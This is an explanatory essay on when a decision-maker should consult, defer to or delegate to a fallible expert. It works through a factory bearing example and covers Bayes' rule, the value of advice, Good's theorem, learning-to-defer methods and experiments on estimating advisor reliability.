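# When an Agent Should Defer to a Fallible Expert

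## What it means to consult, defer to or learn from an expert

Deferring to an expert means letting the expert's judgment replace one's own on some question. The expert usually knows more than the person asking but can still be wrong, and may have aims of their own. Patients dealing with surgeons and company boards dealing with auditors therefore have to decide whether to ask at all, how much weight to give the answer and how much of the decision to hand over.

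Suppose a machine on a production line has started to vibrate. The engineer in charge should stop the line and repair the machine if a bearing is failing, but a shutdown would waste a day's output if the vibration is harmless. She can call a specialist who has examined hundreds of such machines and is often but not always right. The engineer is the agent, meaning the one who has to decide, and the specialist is the expert.

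### Five options

She can decide alone, from the gauges and her own experience, or she can consult, which means hearing the specialist's opinion but still making the decision herself. When she consults, she can correct what she hears. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows day-to-day changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may not be worth the fee to anyone who must use them unchanged, but someone who knows that the model runs two degrees warm can subtract two degrees and have a good forecast.

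How the agent means to use an answer therefore matters as much as how good the answer is. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) considers a decision aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time without it. A user who accepts every recommendation will be right 70% of the time, while one who chooses which to accept will do better or worse than that, depending on how well they choose.

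Accepting every recommendation is a case of deferring, in which the expert's opinion settles the agent's own belief or choice. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2018) describes two models of expertise that roughly match the distinction between deferring and consulting. The first treats the expert as an authority, the second as an advisor. The authority model draws on Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. An authority's word supplies "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". Zagzebski's illustration is a driver at a red light, who may be in a hurry and worried about a fine but does not consider either in deciding to stop, despite remaining aware of both. Similarly, an engineer who defers in this sense remembers what the gauge showed but does not weigh it against the specialist's verdict.

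Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, distinguish global deference, which covers every question, from local deference, which covers only some. In their example, most people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The paper describes deference as a preference for giving someone power of attorney, and makes this precise with a condition called total trust. The condition requires that, for any quantity, someone who learns that the expert's estimate is at least t also estimates it to be at least t.

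The power of attorney in that description covers only opinions, so the agent adopts the expert's opinions but keeps her own values. An agent who delegates goes further and lets the expert make the choice. If the engineer defers, she adopts the specialist's probability that the bearing is failing and weighs it against what a shutdown would cost her factory. If she delegates, the specialist decides, and his own values influence the decision. He can also act on things he noticed but never mentioned.

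A decision-maker can delegate to different degrees. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), the decision-maker sets the permitted actions and the expert chooses among them, much as a firm lets a manager choose investments within limits. The engineer might let the specialist order any repair below a certain price. She could also delegate one decision at a time. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies a learning system that can choose a special action, "delegate", on any round. An advisor then acts for that round only, and the system observes both the advisor's action and its result.

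The last option is to learn the skill by watching the advisor's moves. The engineer can treat each call as a lesson until she can judge vibrations herself. Computer scientists call this imitation learning. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), a learner first copies a stock of the expert's past actions. It then meets new situations, asks what the expert would do in some of them, and retrains on the answers. The hard part is choosing which situations to ask about, since the number of questions may be limited. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) formally define a learner as becoming self-sufficient if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than the number of decisions it makes. A learner that asks 10 times in its first 100 decisions and 100 times in its first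 10,000 is on such a path, because its rate of asking has fallen from 10% to 1%.

The engineer doesn't have to choose one option permanently. She may defer on bearings and decide alone on lubrication, and she may also learn something from a consultation she pays for.

### A warning about the word "agent"

Decision theorists use "agent" for whoever deliberates and acts, which here is the engineer. Economists who write about delegation use it for the expert. In their papers, a "principal", like the engineer, has the authority to decide, and a better-informed "agent", like the specialist, gives advice or receives the power to act. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating control to the agent with only communicating with him. *Delegation and Consultation with Contingent Information* studies a principal who has private information of her own and can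 either consult the agent or delegate the decision.

Other fields use different names for the two parties. Psychologists write of a judge and an advisor, Kosoy of a robot and an advisor, and Plaut and colleagues of an agent and a mentor. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) explains that in prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory, an "expert" is any available source of predictions, good or bad. In the machine-learning literature on "learning to defer", a system that defers usually uses the expert's answer unchanged.

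### Credence, expected payoff, reliability and regret

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Suppose the engineer, before she calls anyone, has a credence of 0.3 that the bearing is failing. Her credence that it is sound must then be 0.7, because the two have to add up to 1.

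The standard rule for acting on credences is to take the option with the highest expected payoff. To calculate an option's expected payoff, the agent multiplies its payoff in each possible situation by the probability she assigns to that situation, then adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a lottery for a holiday, with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. For someone who values Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, the lottery has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. The engineer's options are to stop the line or keep it running, and she calculates the expected payoff of each using her credence that a bearing is failing.

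Reliability is the probability that the expert's answer is right on the kind of question asked. Suppose the specialist's reliability is 0.8, whether the bearing is failing or sound, and he says that it is failing. The engineer's credence that it is failing should now be about 0.63, which is lower than 0.8 because her prior credence was only 0.3. Among 1,000 machines that vibrate like this one, she would expect 300 to have a failing bearing, and the specialist would correctly identify 240 of them. He would also wrongly say that 140 of the 700 sound bearings were failing. Of the 380 bearings he said were failing, 240 would be, or about 63%.

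Bayes' rule does this calculation in general. Write F for "the bearing is failing" and r for the specialist's report:

P(F given r) = P(r given F) × P(F) / [P(r given F) × P(F) + P(r given not-F) × P(not-F)]

With the engineer's numbers, this comes to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. If the specialist had called the bearing sound, the same rule would have lowered the engineer's credence from 0.3 to about 0.10.

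A single figure for reliability can hide how often an expert makes each kind of error. A second specialist might spot 94% of failing bearings but also condemn 26% of sound ones. Over the same 1,000 machines, he too would be right 80% of the time. But when he calls a bearing sound, the chance that it is failing is only about 3%, so his all-clear is more reliable than his colleague's. An agent who can find out how often an expert spots failing bearings and how often he condemns sound ones should use both rates.

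Regret is the payoff an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark, so it depends heavily on which benchmark is chosen. Suppose the engineer handles 100 vibrating machines and makes the right call on 74. The specialist would have been right on 80, and a rival specialist on 85. If each right call earns one point, her regret is 6 against the first specialist, 11 against the better of the two and 26 against a perfect record.

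Researchers use all of these benchmarks and others. Work on prediction with expert advice often compares the learner with the best expert in hindsight. Kosoy compares the learner with the best possible policy for its environment. Montreuil and colleagues use an imaginary decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities but must still choose whom to ask, and how to correct the answer, before hearing it. Plaut and colleagues use the mentor's performance. Because they care about irreparable harm, they measure performance as the chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe. If the mentor's chance is 0.95 and the learner's is 0.90, the regret is 0.05. Because this kind of benchmark includes the expert's mistakes, an engineer with no regret against the first specialist still gets 20 machines in 100 wrong.

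### What the agent has to model

To apply Bayes' rule, the engineer needs to know how likely the specialist is to give each answer if the bearing is failing, and how likely if it is sound. These probabilities make up the agent's model of what the expert knows. *Learning from Experts* (2018), Irene Valsecchi's survey of the field, traces this approach to Morris's 1974 suggestion that consulting an expert is like running an experiment. The opinion is data, and the agent asks how probable that data would be in each state of the world. If an expert would say the same thing either way, his opinion should not change the agent's beliefs. The agent also has to consider where the opinion came from. If the specialist's only evidence is the vibration gauge that the engineer has already read, the two of them will tend to be wrong together, and his agreement should reassure her much less than it might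 seem to.

The specialist may also have a stake in the agent's decision. If he earns a fee for every repair, he has a reason to report failing bearings. The agent needs some idea of the direction and strength of this bias, though she may not know them exactly. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) includes a case in which the decision-maker knows only that the expert is biased towards higher actions than she would choose, and that the bias is no larger than some limit. An expert may also care more about looking competent than about the decision, which gives him a different reason to distort what he says.

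A once-reliable expert may become less reliable. The machines may have changed since the specialist trained, or someone may be feeding him false readings. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) models the first kind of change by letting the expert's probability of being right depend on the date as well as the case. If the specialist's reliability has slipped from 0.8 to 0.6, his verdict of "failing" should raise the engineer's credence from 0.3 to only 0.39. A similar problem arises for the Reflection Principle, a rule that people should treat their future selves as experts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection in which a woman eating spaghetti is confident that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate, yet her future doubts give her no reason to doubt it now.

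Finally, the agent has to predict what will happen after she asks. Montreuil and colleagues assume that getting an answer does not change the outcome, just as a forecast does not change the weather. That is often a fair assumption, but the engineer cannot make it, because the bearing keeps wearing while she waits for a call back. It might seize and wreck the machine for good, which learning theorists call a trap. The specialist may also want to open the casing, which would itself stop the line. If she delegates, she also has to consider whether she could take the decision back.

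### The fields that have studied the problem

Decision theory provides the rule for acting on a credence, which also lets an agent calculate the expected value of an answer before hearing it. Formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that describes belief with mathematics, covers how an agent's credences should relate to an expert's. Dorst and colleagues focus especially on experts who are unsure whether they deserve to be trusted.

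Economists who study advice model the expert as having interests of their own. In the standard model, the expert has information the decision-maker lacks and sends her a message she cannot check, and each knows what the other wants. Economists ask how much information the expert will convey, and whether the decision-maker would do better to let the expert choose.

Psychologists study what people do with advice, usually in experiments where a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and may revise their own. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, covers 143 studies from management and psychology published between 2006 and 2020, and divides them into laboratory experiments and observation inside organisations. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*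 (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) examines what people learn from receiving advice as well as how they use it. Learning theory studies agents that decide repeatedly, including how few questions they need to ask and how much regret is unavoidable.

These literatures are hard to combine. Valsecchi compares the economists' approach with the Bayesian one, which treats the expert's opinion as data. In the economists' models, the expert may mislead, but both sides agree on how the expert's evidence relates to the truth. Bayesian models drop that assumption but usually treat the expert as honest. If the engineer doubts both the competence and the motives of a specialist, she needs elements of both approaches.

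## Working out what a consultation is worth

The engineer with the vibrating machine can put a figure on the specialist's opinion before she calls him. Besides the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule, she needs only the payoffs of her options. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Find the best act without advice, and its expected payoff.
2. For each answer the expert might give, work out the credence it would leave her with and the best act at that credence.
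3. Average the expected payoffs of those acts, weighting each by the chance of hearing that answer.
4. Subtract the payoff found in step 1. The difference is the value of advice.
5. Consult if that value exceeds the fee.

### The repair case

Suppose a repair gains 100 if the bearing is failing and loses 50 if it is sound, while leaving the machine alone gives 0. At the engineer's credence of 0.3 that the bearing is failing, repairing has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so without advice she should leave the machine alone. The two acts are equally good at a credence of 1/3, and she should repair the machine only if her credence rises above that.

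A specialist with a reliability of 0.8 would leave her in one of two positions:

| His answer | Chance of hearing it | Her new credence in a fault | Best act | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Failing" | 0.38 | 0.63 | Repair | 44.7 |
| "Sound" | 0.62 | 0.10 | Leave alone | 0 |

The average is 0.38 × 44.7 + 0.62 × 0, or 17. Since she would have got 0 on her own, his advice is worth 17. Over 1,000 such machines, she would gain 24,000 from the 240 faults he catches and lose 7,000 from his 140 false alarms.

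If a specialist has the same reliability r for both answers, the value of acting on "failing" is 0.3r × 100 − 0.7(1 − r) × 50 = 65r − 35. That is 23.5 at a reliability of 0.9 and 30 for a specialist who is never wrong, so she should pay at most 30 for any opinion on this machine. A fee of 20 is worth paying at a reliability of 0.9 but not at 0.8. These figures assume that r is known, which it seldom is in practice.

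The formula reaches zero at a reliability of about 0.54. Just below that point, even the answer "failing" would leave her credence under 1/3, and she would leave the machine alone whatever he said. His advice is then worth nothing, but it does no harm, because she is free to ignore it. (If he were right less than about 46% of the time, and she knew it, he would become useful again, because she could do the opposite of what he recommended.)

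Advice that could not change what the agent does is worth nothing, however good the expert. If the engineer's credence that the machine is failing were 0.1, a verdict of "failing" from the 0.8 specialist would raise it only to 0.31, and she would still leave the machine alone. If her credence were 0.7, a verdict of "sound" would lower it only to 0.37, and she would still repair the machine. His opinion has value to her only if her credence is between 1/9 and 2/3. It is worth the most, 20, when her credence is 1/3 and she has no preference between the two acts.

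His equally reliable colleague spots 94% of failing bearings but also flags 26% of sound ones as failing. The colleague's advice is worth 19.1 instead of 17, because a missed fault costs her twice as much as a needless repair.

### Good's theorem

In the repair case, free advice is sometimes useless but never harmful. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds for every decision problem that meets certain conditions. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Several people had reached the result earlier, as Torsell recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024). The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left an unpublished proof that later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*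 (1990).

The theorem concerns an agent who maximises expected payoff and updates by Bayes' rule. If she can make an observation for free before choosing, her expected payoff from observing first is at least as high as from choosing at once. "Free" means that she loses nothing by observing, including time and opportunities.

The proof is short. For each act a and each possible answer e, let V(a, e) be the part of a's expected payoff that comes from cases where the answer would be e:

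V(a, e) = sum over states s of P(s) × P(e given s) × payoff of a in s

An agent who chooses now must pick one act to cover all the answers, so she gets the largest total she can from a single act. An agent who waits can pick a separate act for each answer:

choosing now: max over a of [sum over e of V(a, e)]
asking first: sum over e of [max over a of V(a, e)]

The second quantity cannot be smaller, because the agent can still choose the act she would have chosen now, whatever the answer. It is strictly larger unless one act is best for every answer. For the engineer and the 0.8 specialist, V(repair, "failing") is 17 and V(repair, "sound") is −22, while leaving the machine alone gives 0 in both cases. If she chooses now, repairing gives 17 − 22 = −5 and leaving the machine alone gives 0. If she asks first, she can repair only when the answer is "failing", which gives 17 + 0 = 17.

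In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income. If it can set a different tax regime in each state, it can do at least as well as with one national regime, since it could choose the same regime everywhere.

The guarantee covers only the expected payoff, so the specialist may still mislead her about this particular bearing. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989, online 2022) extended the result to evidence that shifts an agent's credences without making her certain of anything, such as an answer half heard over a bad telephone line.

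### When free advice does harm

Good's proof assumes that the agent will use the answer well, but an agent who trusts it too much may not. If the engineer repaired every machine that a specialist of reliability 0.5 said was failing, she would lose 2.5 per machine on average, whereas she could break even by never consulting him.

In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) shows that overreacting to information is more dangerous than underreacting. In his example, an agent starts with a credence of 1/2 and can take a gamble that pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other. She should gamble only if her credence in the good state exceeds 3/5. A favourable signal should raise her credence to 9/16, which is too low to gamble. If she overreacts and raises it to 5/8, she gambles, with an expected loss of about 1.9. Any agent who overreacts can face decisions in which the loss from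 listening is arbitrarily large.

An agent who underreacts, by moving only part of the way from her old credence to the correct one, never does worse with information than with none, but she can do worse with more information than with less. Whitmeyer considers an agent who moves exactly halfway. With a coarse signal that should move her credence to 0 or 3/4, she earns 5 on average in the same gamble. With a finer signal, which splits the 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8, she earns only about 4.6, because after the 5/8 signal she should gamble but is too cautious to.

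Similar trouble arises when someone has fixed in advance how to act on the evidence, as when a regulator applies a set statistical test to a drug company's trial. Suppose a factory rule orders a repair whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. A machine with a 5% chance of a fault is left running, with an expected loss of 0. A weak test that moves the chance either to 0 or to 20% will trigger a repair a quarter of the time, each with an expected loss of 20, so running the test raises the expected loss to 5. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for more information never to hurt, for rules that depend only on the probabilities after the evidence is in. The rule's expected loss must be a concave function of those probabilities, which means the loss at any starting belief must be at least as great as the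 average loss at the beliefs the evidence might lead to. The factory's rule violates this condition at 5%, where the loss is 0 without the test and averages 5 with it.

#### Other people's reactions

Asking an expert can also change what other people do. The owner of a used machine may refuse to sell to a buyer who brings an appraiser. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) contains a game with this structure, in which one player can buy information about the other's move.

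In the 2020 paper's model, a little information helps the buyer, but once it is cheap enough to buy in quantity, the opponent switches to a safer strategy and the buyer ends up with less. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) points to games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first move hurts the second mover. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that in many games between an informed sender and a receiver who must act, gathering facts before asking for advice can leave the receiver worse off.

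Somebody may also have predicted the choice the agent would make without advice. In an example from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take, and you trust her prediction completely. A bystander then offers you a note naming the box with the money. You think the note is 90% likely to be right. If you ignore it, you can expect $1. If you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. This argument relies on causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause.

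In a simpler case from the same essay, a reader about to start a crime novel can first find out who the villain is. Wheeler reports the standard Bayesian reply that such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. That reply works for the novel, because learning who the villain is spoils the suspense. It works less well for the note, because reading it does no harm in itself and the harm comes through the choice that follows.

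#### Distrust of one's own updating

Good's proof also assumes the agent is sure, before she asks, that she will respond rationally to the answer. Someone who expects to be forgetful or prone to wishful thinking has a reason not to listen. Ahmed and Salow argue that even a careful reasoner can be in this position if her observations are inexact. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position to three neighbouring ones, with the true position in the middle. If the hand is at 53, she is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Her evidence therefore favours even when the true number is odd, and odd when it is even. If she were offered a bet on odd and a bet on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it wins, she would buy the losing one every time she looked, and she knows this in advance.

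It is controversial whether evidence can work like that. Critics of the example hold that a person can always tell what her evidence is, and would therefore work out that the hand was at 53. Ahmed and Salow need only the weaker claim that the theorem depends on a disputed view of observation.

They also discuss people who dislike risk in ways that expected-payoff theory forbids. Such a person may prefer not to have partial information because she foresees that it would lead her to choose an option she now rejects. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that, under plausible decision rules, Good's theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

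Ahmed and Salow replace the theorem with the principle that it is always worth making one's act depend on the true answer to a question, if one can do so for free. For example, the engineer could fit a switch that stops the line when a bearing fails, and benefit without learning anything. Asking an expert is useful to the extent that it also makes one's act depend on the true answer.

### When to hand the case over

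So far the engineer has kept the decision. If she can instead let the specialist decide, she should do so when her expected loss exceeds his expected loss plus the fee. A loss is the payoff forgone by acting wrongly, which is 100 for leaving a failing bearing alone and 50 for a needless repair. At a credence of 0.3, her expected loss from acting alone is 30. The 0.8 specialist's is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 50 = 13. The difference is 17, the same as the value of his advice, because she would have followed either answer.

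The two figures differ when she would sometimes overrule him. At a credence of 0.1, her expected loss is 10 and his is 11, so handing over the case raises the expected loss by 1 even if he charges nothing. If she heard his opinion and ignored it, the expected loss would stay at 10.

Computer scientists study this rule under the name "learning to defer". It goes back to a 1970 analysis by C. K. Chow of systems that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty c. Such a system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel added a particular human expert, in a framework that *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes as comparing the model's confidence with the human's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then derived the rule that minimises errors when asking carries no penalty. Under this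 rule, the system hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's own best answer. They also devised a training method that leads to this rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

An agent should hand over the cases where the expert's help reduces its expected loss by more than the fee, and these may not be the cases it is most unsure about. Handing over the most uncertain cases, as in Chow's analysis, works if the expert is equally good at everything, but experts tend to find some cases harder than others. Suppose the engineer is right 60% of the time about a new type of pump and 85% of the time about old motors. The specialist, who has hardly seen the pump, is right 55% of the time about it and 99% of the time about motors. Suppose also that each error counts as a loss of 1 and the specialist's fee is 0.05. Handing over the pumps would raise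 the engineer's expected loss on them from 0.40 to 0.50, while handing over the motors would lower it from 0.15 to 0.06. She should therefore hand over the motors and keep the pumps, even though she is less sure about the pumps.

Sometimes the agent can also suspend judgment. Pruss (2011), in *When should you adopt an expert's opinion over your own?*, counts a false belief as about 2.3 times as bad as a true one is good, and considers an expert who is right 95% of the time. When the agent and the expert disagree, adopting the expert's opinion is better than suspending judgment only if the agent is right less than 89% of the time, because disagreement from a more reliable agent is a substantial sign that the expert has made a mistake.

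### What handing over leaves out

A rule that picks either the agent's answer or the expert's can fail to use everything the two know. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. A machine knows one fact from the patient's vital signs, and a doctor knows the other from talking to the patient. Alone, each can only narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities, so each is right half the time. Any rule that uses only the machine's information to choose between their answers is also right at most half the time, but a model that receives both facts is always right.

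Pugnana and colleagues also work out which cases an agent should ask about when she can't ask about all of them. If she can ask about a tenth of her cases, she should rank them by how much the expert's input would reduce her expected loss and ask about the top tenth, leaving out any where asking would not help.

Using an expert's answer well may take practice, which makes its value hard to measure at first. In Montreuil and colleagues' example of the weather model that runs warm, someone still learning to correct the forecasts will make errors that are partly her own. She may conclude that the forecasts are not worth the fee and stop asking, so she never learns the correction. The researchers' algorithm estimates how much of the past error came from unfinished learning and favours experts who might still prove worthwhile. On four test data streams, it had lower costs, including fees, than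 seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

### Choosing the expert and the expert's information together

An agent can often decide what the expert sees. The engineer might pay for an oil analysis and send it to the specialist along with the vibration readings. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the deferral rule to this choice. The agent picks an expert and a source of information together, before seeing what the source contains. For each expert, she finds the source with the lowest expected loss plus source fee, with "no source" as one option. She then adds each expert's own fee and picks the pair with the lowest total.

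Choosing the expert before considering the analysis can give a worse result. Suppose two specialists charge the same, and one is wrong 20% of the time and the other 25%. An oil analysis costs the equivalent of 3 percentage points of error. It reduces the first specialist's error rate only to 18%, because he rarely uses chemistry, but it reduces the second's to 10%. An engineer who starts by picking the better unaided specialist will skip the analysis, because it would raise the total of error and analysis fee from 20 points to 21. With the second specialist and the analysis, the total would be 13.

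The paper also shows that an obvious training method for this task can fail. The method multiplies a score for choosing the expert by a score for choosing the source of extra information. In one example, the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without extra information, but the method favours the second because the 0.90 loss counts against the first expert, even though nobody would choose that option.

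The proposed alternative estimates each pair's error rate separately for cases where a fixed reference expert is right and cases where it is wrong, then averages the two rates, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs. If a pair errs 10% of the time when the reference expert is right and 60% when it is wrong, and the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. This method uses more of the data because the reference expert's record is available for every training case, including those where nobody obtained the extra information.

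In tests on checking factual claims and detecting fraud, this method had the lowest average cost at every fee tried, though the margins were small. At one fee level for each task, its average cost was 0.576 on factual claims and 0.253 on fraud, compared with 0.584 and 0.258 for the standard alternative. The "experts" in both tests were machine-learning models, whose answers with and without each source are easy to record. An engineer would find it harder to learn how much an oil analysis helps each of her specialists.

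## Estimating how reliable the expert is

The specialist's advice was worth 17 to the engineer because she knew that he was right 80% of the time. Suppose she calls a new specialist who she thinks is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 45% of the time).

If she will consult him only once, she needs only the average reliability, 70%. In the repair case, acting on an opinion of reliability r is worth 65r − 35, which is 26.75 for the good specialist and −5.75 for the poor one. The average of those two values is 10.5, the same value the formula gives for r = 0.7.

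If she has more machines to ask about, it helps to know which type of specialist he is. She could follow a good specialist's advice and do the opposite of what a poor one recommends. Doing the opposite is worth 0.75. His advice would then be worth 13.75 per machine on average, 3.25 more than before. With 40 more machines, finding out his type would be worth up to 130.

A short test would get her much of that. If she asks him about five machines whose condition she already knows, the average value of his later advice rises to about 12.9. She should follow his advice if he got four or five right, ignore it if he got three, and do the opposite if he got fewer. The test would be worthless if the poor type were right 60% of the time, because she would then follow his free advice whatever the result. It would be useful again if he charged enough, or if she had someone else to call.

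### Updating on a track record

The simplest evidence is a count of right and wrong answers. The engineer can describe her uncertainty about the specialist's reliability with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Her starting estimate is a / (a + b), and the sum a + b is roughly the number of past cases that her starting opinion is worth. After s right answers and f wrong ones, she adds s to a and f to b:

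expected reliability = (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose she starts with a = 7 and b = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.7 with the weight of ten cases. If the specialist then gets 17 out of 20 right, her estimate rises to 24/30, or 0.8, and its standard deviation falls from 0.14 to 0.07. If she had started with a = 70 and b = 30, the same record would have raised her estimate only to 0.725.

The agent can base its starting estimate of an expert's reliability on the kind of work the expert does. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* argues that true expertise develops only where cues are reliably related to outcomes and people have the opportunity to learn those relationships. A specialist who usually sees the bearing after someone removes it therefore deserves a higher starting estimate than one who never learns what happened to the machines he judged.

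A count can mislead if the engineer learns the truth only in some cases. Suppose she opens a machine only when the specialist says it is failing, and never finds out about the others. About 63% of the 0.8 specialist's alarms are right, so she would underestimate him if she took that figure as his reliability. She can avoid this by opening a few of the machines he calls sound, which also lets her estimate his two error rates separately.

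People do not always learn much from an expert's track record. *Context of advice*, a review of advice-taking experiments, describes a series in which participants forecast stock prices. Labels describing the advisor's expertise substantially affected how much participants used the advice, but experience of the advisor's performance had no clear effect until the follow-up experiments.

#### A record for each kind of question

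A single count across all topics hides the difference between a specialist's skill with motors and his skill with pumps. Separate counts would show the difference, but each would grow slowly. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) addresses this problem for a language model that can consult six other models. The system fits a regression that uses the question, the answer's source and the answer's content to predict whether the answer is right. Every source starts with an estimated reliability of 1/2. Each checked answer then changes the estimate for that source on similar questions, with larger changes when the estimate is still uncertain.

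The system also keeps a record of the central model's own answers, so that it can decide whether to consult at all. It estimates the model's accuracy with advice as

T × ρ + (1 − T) × (κ − δ)

where T is the estimated reliability of the best advisor, κ is the model's chance of being right alone, ρ is its accuracy when it has trustworthy advice, and δ is the accuracy it loses to bad advice. The model consults if this figure is at least κ. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, a model that is right 70% of the time alone should consult if T is at least 0.5. One that is right 80% of the time alone should require 0.67.

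The researchers tested the system by replacing some of the advisors' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder group of tasks, the model Qwen3-14B was right 66.5% of the time alone. When it always saw the advisors' answers and had no memory of their reliability, its accuracy was 69.8% with no answers replaced and 50.6% with all of them replaced. With the memory, its accuracy was 76.1% and 68.6% in those two conditions, and the share of questions on which it consulted fell from 90% to 21%. The model also needed the option of not consulting. A version that weighted advisors by reliability but had to consult every time eventually did worse than the model alone, because knowing which advisor is best does not help much if they are all bad.

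Feedback on about 170 answers, fewer than 1% of the questions, was enough for a clear improvement. That is encouraging for agents that can rarely check an answer, but the checks in this test were always correct, and an engineer's checks might not be.

### What the advice itself reveals

The engineer can infer something about the specialist's reliability from his verdict, before she learns whether it is correct. Only 30% of these machines have a failing bearing, so a good specialist will call most of them sound. The good specialist says "sound" 68% of the time, while the poor one says it 48% of the time. Hearing "sound" should therefore raise her credence that he is the good one from 0.5 to 0.59, and hearing "failing" should lower it to 0.38.

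*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested whether people make this inference. Its 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer drew from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised advisor, pictured as a robot, recommended a colour. Each robot was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time).

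Each of the 15 rounds had two draws with the same robot. The first recommendation was free. For most of the experiment the second cost 5 points, and a correct guess earned 500. Participants learned how they had done, and which kind of robot they had, only after the second guess. When they decided whether to buy the second recommendation, their only clue to the robot's quality was the colour it had recommended first.

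Let p be the share of green balls. A perfect robot recommends green with probability p, and a defective one with probability 1/2. Since the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives:

P(perfect given green) = p / (p + 1/2)
P(perfect given blue) = (1 − p) / (1 − p + 1/2)

If q is the chance that the robot is perfect, its next recommendation is right with probability q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2. A participant without advice should guess green and will be right with probability p. The recommendation is therefore worth 500 × [(1 + q)/2 − p] points, or nothing if that is negative.

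| Green balls | First advice | Chance robot is perfect | Chance next advice is right | Worth in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Green | 0.55 | 0.77 | 86.4 |
| 6 | Blue | 0.44 | 0.72 | 61.1 |
| 7 | Green | 0.58 | 0.79 | 45.8 |
| 7 | Blue | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0 |

So participants should have bought the advice in every case but the last. In the main one-robot sessions, they bought it 55% of the time with six green balls and 49% with seven. Whether the robot had first recommended green or blue made no significant difference. It also didn't affect how much they offered in the last five rounds, when they named their own price.

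Many participants followed simpler rules. Depending on the treatment, between 22% and 34% either bought all the advice on offer in every round or never bought any. The others tended to repeat their previous choice if their last guess had been right, even though each round used new robots.

The researchers asked 99 of the participants how likely the robot was to be perfect. With seven green balls, the average answer was 4.8 percentage points higher after green than after blue, when it should have been 21 points higher. With six, the answers did not differ significantly, when they should have differed by 10 points. About half of these participants did not change their estimate in response to the colour. Those who gave higher estimates were no more likely to buy.

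Participants used the advice to guess the colour of the ball, but they drew few conclusions from it about the robot. They usually followed the advice, especially when it was green, and mostly guessed green when they had no advice. They were not paid for accurate estimates of the robot's quality, so some may not have tried hard. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, evaluators who had a financial reason to be accurate, and who also saw the true colour, ranked advisors much as Bayes' rule implies. The result with the robot still matters for theories in which experts distort their advice to protect their reputation, since those theories assume that clients judge experts by what they say.

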